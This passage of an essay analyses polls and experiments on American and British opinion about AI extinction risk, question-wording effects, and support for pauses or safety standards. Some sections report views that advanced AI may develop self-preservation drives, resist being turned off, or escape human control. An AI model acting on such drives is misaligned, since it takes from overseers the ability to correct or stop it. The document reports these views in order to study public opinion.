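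Some of these answers probably express dislike more than a judgement about intelligence. Americans rated AI above Republicans by 15 points and above Democrats by 13, but above the average person by only 4. Most Americans lean towards one of the two parties, so the average person can hardly be much more intelligent than supporters of both. YouGov found that supporters of each party lowered their ratings of the other side more than they raised those of their own. But partisanship does not explain everything, because even among Republicans, more said that AI thinks better than Trump than said it thinks worse.

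A month earlier, people had seemed much less impressed. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reported a June poll in which only 21% of adults under 45 said AI was better than humans at reasoning and thinking, and 38% said it was worse. Among older adults, the figures were 14% and 47%. The wording is a more likely reason for the difference than a change of opinion within a few weeks, because the June question was about "humans" and the July question was about the average person. Someone can think AI is better than the average person and still doubt that it is better than the most capable people.

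According to YouGov, twice as many Americans now consider computers more intelligent than people as did in 2022, though they are still a minority. In a survey conducted in February and March 2026, 19% said that some technology was already more intelligent than people, and 46% thought this was likely to happen eventually. However, Gallup (2026) found that in several areas of work, fewer people than before thought AI does a task better than a person, and more thought it does the task about as well.

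### Good at translation, bad at running a business

In the July poll, people rated AI above humans at answering factual questions (44% to 18%) and slightly above them at complex reasoning (33% to 28%), but below them at questions that need creativity (25% to 37%). In June, 83% agreed with a statement adapted from an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. The pollsters did not tell them that it came from the pope.

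In a survey that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how AI compares with people who do each task professionally, and how it will compare in ten years' time. The table combines "much better" with "somewhat better", and "much worse" with "somewhat worse".

| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
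| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Writing legislation | 12% | 47% | 17% | 44% |
| Running a business | 12% | 52% | 14% | 44% |
| Choosing job candidates | 12% | 50% | 17% | 42% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 57% | 13% | 52% |

People think AI is good at languages and software but poor at tasks that involve power over others, such as running companies, hiring and making laws. They are also reluctant to give it that kind of authority. When YouGov asked whom they trusted more to make decisions about deadly force, 53% chose military leaders and 3% chose the military's AI systems.

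The forecasts are surprisingly close to the ratings of AI today, given how fast AI has been improving. They also seem at odds with another answer in the same survey, in which 10% said AI was already more intelligent than people and 44% thought it likely that it eventually would be. Only 14% expected AI to be better than professionals at running a business in ten years. So at least around 40% of Americans think AI already is, or is likely to become, more intelligent than people, but do not expect it to be better than professionals at running a business within a decade.

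Some of them may think that superior intelligence is more than ten years away. Others may take "intelligent" to mean good at intelligence tests, and see running a business as a different skill. If so, they already make the distinction that the argument from human hierarchies depends on. Nobody asked them to explain, so the survey cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

### Three years of the same question

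It is hard to tell whether public worry about AI is growing. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) points out that most surveys cover a single moment, so comparable opinion data on AI over many years are rare. One exception is a YouGov question, repeated in nearly identical words, about how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

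In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the question, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November, and the April 2026 survey found 45%. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so its result is indistinguishable from the one three years earlier, even though AI had become far more capable.

Worry may have fallen and risen again in between. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that 36% were concerned in a late 2024 survey, which apparently used the same wording. The survey took place after the first excitement over chatbots and before AI agents were in the news. One low reading is not enough to establish a trend, but the usual margin of error can't explain a drop of that size.

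Concern has also shifted politically, although the total has been stable. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Liberals make up roughly a quarter of American adults, so their 19-point rise alone would add about 5 points to the national figure. That figure had not risen by April 2026, so either much of the rise among liberals came later or a fall among moderates had cancelled it out.

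Other surveys also suggest that the political divide is recent. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, which runs online psychology studies, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. All the demographic traits in the study together explained only 8% of the differences in concern. By February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that some technology would end the human race. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The three questions differed, so the sizes of the gaps cannot be compared.

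People often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from politicians they already support. By late September, a senator on the left wanted to ban superintelligence and President Trump, a Republican, opposed slowing AI down, so people on both sides had a position to follow. If conservatives were following Trump, one would expect them to have become less worried about extinction since 2023, but they have not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that about 8 in 10 adults told the AP-NORC poll in October that it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

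Using AI did not seem to reassure people in 2023, when YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Seeing what AI could do may have made people worry, or perhaps frequent users were younger and read more about the subject. The connection may have weakened since. YouGov reports that Republicans now use AI more than Democrats do, and Republicans are less worried about it.

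### People with AI or AI on its own

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was published on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon's resignation. It reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is far higher than in YouGov's series. This is not evidence of a sudden rise, because it is much easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race.

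The Quinnipiac pollsters also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. More people chose humans using AI, by 52% to 33%. A question about human survival alone does not show what people are picturing. Even if everybody who chose autonomous agents was also among the 73% concerned about human survival, they would make up only 45% of that group, so more than half of the group did not choose AI acting on its own as the greater worry.

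More than a third of Americans may fear loss of control, because respondents who were very worried about both dangers still had to choose one, and people have much more experience of criminals and hostile governments than of disobedient machines. But the result limits how much the argument from human hierarchies could reassure the public. A superintelligence that obeyed people as clever staff obey a boss would also obey the people whom most respondents worry about.

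A Quinnipiac University poll found that most Americans have little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. 45% had none at all, 29% had not so much, 21% had some and 3% had a lot. This distrust could weaken the extinction warning, because several of those executives have given it themselves and people who distrust them may dismiss it as advertising. But people who believe the danger is real are unlikely to be reassured that these executives are in charge of preventing it.

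People's view of AI in their own lives has moved less. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. The warnings and the attack on Hugging Face came between the two polls. People may have heard about them and still judged AI mainly by their own experience of it. The balance was already negative, as it is in all five surveys that *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares.

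### Outside the United States

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and extinction far more often than people in other countries, where the evidence is mostly about general feelings toward AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%, so American opinion is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world.

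Britons' views on machine intelligence look fairly similar to Americans'. YouGov regularly asks about 2,000 Britons whether robots will ever be more intelligent than humans. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) reports that in October 2023, 50% thought robots would be able to become more intelligent than humans, and 19% thought the opposite. The word "robots" is unfortunate, since many people will imagine a metal body rather than a program in a data centre. After the warnings of September 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain too.

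### The reasons doubters give

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, and to explain their answer in their own words. About 31% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes. An explanation could contain more than one theme, or none. The last column below shows which of the four premises each theme seems to dispute.

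| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | None |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | None in particular |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Capability |
| AI will be under human control | 8.8% | Conflict or correction |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI is not intelligent, conscious or independent enough | 5.0% | Capability or conflict |
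| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Power |

Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and others thought climate change would do its damage sooner. This kind of reply was the most common, and it does not dispute the argument itself. Younger doubters gave it more often than older ones (43% to 28%). Rethink Priorities points out that someone can think AI is a smaller problem than nuclear war and still want the government to do something about it.

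The people who said "not yet" were often judging by the technology they had at home. "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages," one wrote. Another had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later it had not. Many seemed to think there was no reason to worry yet if AI could not cause extinction today. That follows only if there will be enough time to act once AI becomes dangerous, which few of them argued. Their reason is also weaker now, because the AI of late 2026 is much more capable than the AI of 2023.

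Those who expected humans to stay in control mostly said that a machine does only what people program it to do. One asked why nobody could just shut off the computer. These are everyday versions of LeCun's arguments and have the same problem, which is that developers train AI systems instead of writing their aims line by line. A few people thought AI could not be dangerous without consciousness or emotions. Häggström's example of the heat-seeking missile is a good answer to them, and fewer people may now assume that AI will never be conscious. In April 2026, 40% of Americans told YouGov that some AI systems were already conscious or would eventually be, and 33% thought they would not.

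Almost nobody disputed the power premise. The closest any theme came was the claim that AI could not cause extinction because it has no body, which only two people made. Patel, Ceglowski and Grace have spent the most effort on this premise, but it hardly occurred to ordinary doubters, at least in 2023.

### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The researchers rated how much they agreed with nine statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

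Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, and 42% thought AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. On the conflict premise, 37% expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, while 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On the correction premise, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

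Field found that these answers tended to go together. Researchers who thought of AI as a tool tended to think that people could switch it off and that the risks were overstated. Those who thought of it as an agent that might resist control were more likely to take catastrophic risk seriously. If that is right, many disagreements about the separate steps of the argument come from one disagreement about what kind of thing an advanced AI would be.

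He also suspects that many sceptics rejected the argument without knowing it well. About 63% of the researchers had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that different aims lead to the same intermediate goals, or knew only the name. Among those who knew the field's work on supervising very capable AI, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. When Field gave the researchers short texts to read, including one by Stuart Russell on the dangers, their opinions hardly changed. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments was not the only reason for their views, though people can learn only so much from a short excerpt. Familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence"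 was also only weakly linked to the belief that the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The sample has problems too. Only about one in ten of the people he contacted replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. About ten of the 111 were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.9 for academics. A gap that large is probably real, but about ten people, mostly from one programme, cannot represent the whole field.

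### An argument that nobody has polled

No survey appears to have measured how many people accept the argument from human hierarchies, such as professors answering to deans. The argument is not among the themes that Rethink Priorities found; people who expected humans to stay in control talked about programming and off switches. It is also not among Field's nine statements, which he took from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, so it was probably not one of the objections they raised most often.

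More people may accept it than mention it, because an open question captures only the reasons that come to mind first, and people often agree with a reason they would not have thought of themselves. For example, only 8.8% of the doubters in Rethink Priorities' survey mentioned human control without prompting, whereas 35% of the researchers Field surveyed agreed with a ready-made sentence about turning AI off. The two groups are very different, but how each survey asked probably explains part of the gap.

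So far, commentary is the only evidence of how popular the argument is. LeCun has repeated it for years to large audiences, and Patel's essay drew many replies, several from readers who disagreed. Both men are influential, but people who reply to an essay about intelligence and power are not a representative sample of the public. A pollster could learn more by asking the 52% of Americans who think AI is a better thinker than Trump whether they expect AI ever to have more power than a president.

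## How question wording and competing concerns change poll results

Within one year, pollsters put the share of Americans who think AI could or will destroy humanity at 27%, 53% and 78%. The figures differ because the pollsters asked different questions and counted different answers towards the total, not because opinion changed that much.

The lowest figure comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) and the middle one from Yahoo/YouGov (2025). The highest comes from a poll the London firm Public First ran for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes how the poll was conducted, and Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) gives the total of 78%. (Sputnik is a Russian state news agency, but its breakdown agrees with The Express Tribune's.) In the table, text in quotation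 marks is the pollster's exact wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

| Sponsor and pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is the prediction that "AI will destroy humanity" to come true "at some point in the future"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
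| Politico, Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 78% at least a small risk |

### What counts as believing in the risk

Politico's 78% is the sum of four answers. Of the people polled, 17% said it was almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant, 26% called it moderate and 15% called it small. Another 7% saw no risk, and the rest gave no answer. A headline writer could accurately report 17%, 37%, 63% or 78%, depending on which answers they counted. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, counted everyone who called the risk moderate or higher, but someone who calls a risk moderate is not necessarily terrified.

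Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, would be among the 78% in Politico's poll. But if The Argument had asked him whether extinction was likely, he could truthfully have said no, and he would have been counted with people who dismiss the idea entirely. Asking whether extinction is likely misses people who find even a small chance of it intolerable, while asking whether there is any risk at all includes people who barely worry about AI.

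It is harder to explain why Yahoo/YouGov's figure is twice The Argument's, since both polls asked what was likely. A change of opinion is a poor explanation, because belief would have had to halve in seven months while AI was improving fast, and YouGov's long-running question about concern showed no such fall. The difference between adults and registered voters doesn't help explain the gap either, since a sample of voters should, if anything, be more worried. Voters are older on average, and in a June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that studies public opinion on AI, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

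The choice of answers probably explains some of the gap. YouGov's four answers add up to 100%, so nobody is shown as unsure, although 13% of people in the same survey were unsure whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. In Politico's poll, about 15% gave no answer on extinction. If 15% of YouGov's sample were unsure but split evenly between likely and unlikely, YouGov's figure would have been about 46% without them. "Destroy humanity" is also a looser phrase than "extinction", because some people may take it to mean destroying what makes us human while leaving everyone alive.

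### People who agree with everything

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people do this to be polite or to finish quickly, and people also tend to think of reasons for a statement rather than against it. In an experiment by the Pew Research Center, 55% of Americans agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength. When Pew offered diplomacy as the alternative, 33% chose military strength.

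Yahoo/YouGov asked people to judge a list of predictions one at a time, which can have a similar effect to asking whether they agree with a statement. Between 53% and 64% called each of the five predictions likely, including two that are hard to reconcile. AI never surpassing human intelligence seemed likely to 61%, and AI becoming so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it seemed likely to 63%. Since those figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of people must have called both likely.

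Someone with no idea what will happen might reasonably call both outcomes "somewhat likely", meaning only that either could happen. So the 34% who said AI was somewhat likely to destroy humanity may have meant the same thing. The 20% who said "very likely" are better evidence of a firm belief, and their share is close to the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that it was almost certain.

The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures by asking people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement. Its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, shows that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Another statement, which 84% agreed with, said both that there is a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should address it. Someone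 who doubted that the risk was serious but saw no harm in Congress looking into it had no way to say so.

Support was lower among the same people when the institute described a proposal along with what its supporters and critics say. It ranged from 55% for working with other countries on safety standards to 71% for mandatory tests before release. The proposals themselves explain part of the difference, because hardly anyone objects to an off switch when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks.

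Agreement bias has limits, though, because people do reject statements about AI that go further than their own views. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI regardless of the benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it.

### A ban against two different rivals

The alternative offered matters even more in questions about policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll that asked 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel to choose between policies. One option was a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved that such systems would be safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

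At least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards. Those answers are consistent for someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no rules least. The institute reads the support for a ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" more than a call for prohibition.

Other pollsters have asked about a pause or a ban in different ways. Common Dreams reports that Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about Sanders and Casar's bill. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) gives the result of a question that began with the statement that some experts had proposed a pause. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey in which people first read short explanations of terms such as "superhuman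 AI".

| Poll | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% support, 16% oppose |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Whether and when superhuman AI should be developed | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
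| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A ban on more powerful AI "for the time being", or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, published September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
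| Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause because AI is already "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |

When people could only support or oppose a pause, support led by 51 points in Verasight's poll. In Data for Progress's poll, combined support for a pause or a ban led by 43. The lead was 17 points when Politico's pollsters also gave a reason to continue. When they then asked about falling behind other countries, 43% would accept falling behind to make AI safer, while 37% would accept the risk from AI to keep the United States ahead, according to Sputnik. Politico's poll took place within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, when one would expect unusually high support for a pause, so the smaller leads are more likely due to the wording than to a change in public mood.

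The Future of Life Institute's 64% figure includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was safe. For AI that only matches experts, the institute reports the two groups separately, with 17% saying never and 40% saying not until it was proven safe. In the same survey, 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause, so at least 37% wanted both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have just chosen the more cautious answer each time. The institute published these results the same month it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. That doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor decides which questions to ask and which answers to combine.

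CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This can be consistent with the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop some development for good. The AI Policy Institute's forced choices show that many people will accept a ban if it is the only cautious option offered, but will choose a milder one if they can.

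The institute's questions made standards look especially attractive. Under the standards option, models would need guardrails to stop people from using them to make biological weapons and to keep the models from escaping human control. Hubinger says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, so nobody can promise that such guardrails would work. A voter who assumed they would work could expect the safety of a ban along with the benefits of better AI. The description of the ban was also favorable, since it left out any medical advances the ban might delay.

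It is also surprising that only 21% chose a ban over standards, given that 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. At least 48% of the voters agreed with that statement and still chose standards over the ban. These voters may think AI smarter than humans is a long way off, and want to let companies improve today's systems in the meantime. Or they may have thought standards would be enough to stop companies from building it before they can control it.

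Polls about competition with other countries show the same effect. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose a priority, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers freedom to innovate. But in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as a highly important aim of AI policy, Ortutay and Sanders report. Many people seem to care more about America's lead than about developers' freedom, but less about either than about keeping AI under control.

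### Worry without priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely and did not name AI, only about 2% did both. Roughly two-thirds of the voters who named AI therefore did not think it was likely to end humanity, though rounding makes this estimate imprecise. Most of them presumably cared about AI for other reasons, such as jobs.

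An open question produced a similar result. In June 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words. The economy came first at 34%, and the lowest issue listed was climate change at 1%. AI was not listed, so any mentions of it could only have been among the 6% of "other" answers.

AI looks far more important when people rate aims separately than when they name their top two issues. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, conducted from 24 to 28 September. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. People can call any number of aims very important, but when they can name only two issues, choosing AI may mean leaving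 out another concern, such as the price of groceries.

Neither question about likelihood gives a date by which extinction would happen, which is one reason someone might expect it and still put another issue first. A person who thinks AI will end humanity in 200 years has little reason to vote on it now. People also worry about other disasters. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race in 2023, at least four other possible causes worried more people than AI did.

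Distrust of the people giving the warning is probably not the main reason. In a Politico poll reported by The Express Tribune, about half of Americans said AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe their warnings, and 26% said the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful.

People seem to care more about dangers that affect them directly. In a July survey for Third Way, a centrist think tank, voters were most worried about immediate risks to themselves and their families (Whittaker, 2026, *Proceed with Caution*). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate all day and night.

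Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks priorities could change quickly once people feel the effects of AI. He compares the issue to abortion. Before Roe v. Wade was overturned, polls showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The Argument conducted its poll before the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

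### Data centres and the midterms

Voters have little reason to choose a candidate because of AI if they see no difference between the parties. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling AI, but people who disapprove may still doubt that the Democrats would do better.

No published survey appears to have measured whether AI changed votes in the November 2026 midterms. The election results can't show this either, because voters chose on many issues at once. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan after backing proposals similar to Sanders's, but a Democrat who had never mentioned AI might also have won. Even a low-priority issue could decide a close race. If a fifth of the 6% who named AI switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 2.4 points.

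Candidates' choice of topics is weaker evidence of what concerns voters, but it is easier to find. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that most Democrats who were asked about a moratorium on data centres in late 2025 rejected it. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for states to pause construction, while likely presidential candidates avoided taking up Sanders's proposal to pause AI itself. William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for the House in Michigan partly by appealing to fears about data centres, according to Common Dreams. Politicians apparently thought that campaigning on local data centres would win more votes than campaigning on superintelligence.

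Support for banning data centres also depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% would ban new ones in their community if the alternative was data centres with no rules for AI, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safety rules and help for displaced workers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked a simpler question in February and March and found 49% opposed to new data centres in their area, 21% in favour and 30% choosing "neither". Some opponents may fear what AI could become, but others may only be worried about noise and electricity prices.

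AI's advice could also have influenced the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Nobody knows how many of them voted differently as a result.

### Which results hold up

Few people support unrestricted AI development, however pollsters word the question. Only 5% told the Future of Life Institute that companies should develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and only 8% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 17% chose no regulation even when the only alternative was a ban. Safety standards are popular in every version of the question, including the Quinnipiac University Poll, in which 86% supported independent standards for AI companies. AP-NORC's finding that 64% thought AI was developing too fast is particularly useful because the question also offered "too slow" and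 "about right", and the sample was not made up of volunteers.

Concern also appears in both parties across polls, but the size of the gap between them varies. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. The gap was only 5 points when the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards and no regulation, with 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans choosing standards. Politico's pollsters found that Harris voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly divided (44% to 40%).

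Many millions of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, since 17% chose even the strictest answer, "almost certain". The claim that most Americans expect it rests on Yahoo/YouGov's question, and The Argument's result contradicts it. Similarly, most Americans support a pause or a ban when the alternative is doing nothing, but not when they can choose standards meant to keep AI under control. None of these pollsters asked people to choose between a ban and standards that might fail.

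## What experiments show about changing people's minds

Polls record opinions but seldom show what would change them, so researchers have shown people arguments, articles and slogans about AI and recorded how they respond. Reports of this work often fail to distinguish between believing the risk is real, wanting rules, and being willing to act. Someone may believe AI could kill everybody but oppose new laws because they expect the government to write bad ones. Someone else may want strict laws but never sign a petition for them.

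### Believing that the risk is real

In 2024 AI Impacts tested its list of arguments for AI risk, which includes the second species argument, on about 570 Americans in four polls. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports the results. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again.

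In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same estimate as before, 20% gave a higher one and 15% a lower one. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If everyone who changed their estimate had tossed a coin to decide the direction, a gap at least this large between the numbers of higher and lower estimates would appear about 7% of the time, so the small rise could be due to chance.

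The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to develop catastrophic tools, or change coming too fast. The second species argument and others about dangerous new agents ranked lower. That fits the Quinnipiac poll, in which more people worried about humans using AI than about AI acting alone. But only about 45 people read each argument. At the average rates, nine would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, so two or three people could change an argument's place in the ranking.

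AI Impacts included a dummy among the eleven, presented as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. Asking people how compelling they find a message may therefore be a poor way to learn whether it changes their minds.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction. A reader of the results suggested that this may have sounded reassuring, because respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The result casts some doubt on campaigns that rely on famous signatures, though a higher number might have had the opposite effect.

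In the first of the four polls, each argument came with counterarguments. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates went up overall. Most message tests show people only one side, so they probably overstate how persuasive the same message would be in public, where someone usually argues against it.

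How researchers measure a change also matters. *Effective AI Outreach* describes an advocate's pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. Both the materials and the method differed from AI Impacts'. When people who have just read a warning are asked whether it worried them, they can easily guess which answer the questioner hopes for. That answer is less obvious if researchers instead compare people's answers from before and after the reading.

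### An evening at Harvard

A much longer presentation seems to have changed people's views more. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who put counterarguments to him. Audience questions followed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

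Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Of these, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down, and the average rose by about 6 points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their answers both times.

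People who attend such an event are not typical. Harvard had advertised it mainly to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences and to subscribers to the Harvard Book Store's mailing list. About half of the 89 worked outside academia, 13 were retired and only four were undergraduates. People who found the book's title ridiculous had little reason to attend. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence calling extinction risk a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

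How far people moved depended on how much they already knew. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject.)

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

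The newcomers' shift is the most interesting result, because most of the public are newcomers too. The experts' shift amounts to two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from one of Kestin's objections, which was that models trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values.

Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, this audience heard counterarguments and still moved up on average, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. But the study had no comparison group, and of the roughly 180 people who attended, 40 answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the 89 who answered both would look more persuadable than the whole room. Nobody surveyed them again a month later. Soares was also both the speaker and an author of the study, so it comes from people who want extinction warnings to work.

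### What a frightening packet changes

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) found that describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", made little or no difference to the views of 815 Americans. They were testing a complaint critics sometimes make, that writers make AI seem more alarming by using such language. Participants read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, written in either human or neutral terms, and answered questions about AI before and after.

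A fifth group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether one reading session could change people's minds. Afterwards, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

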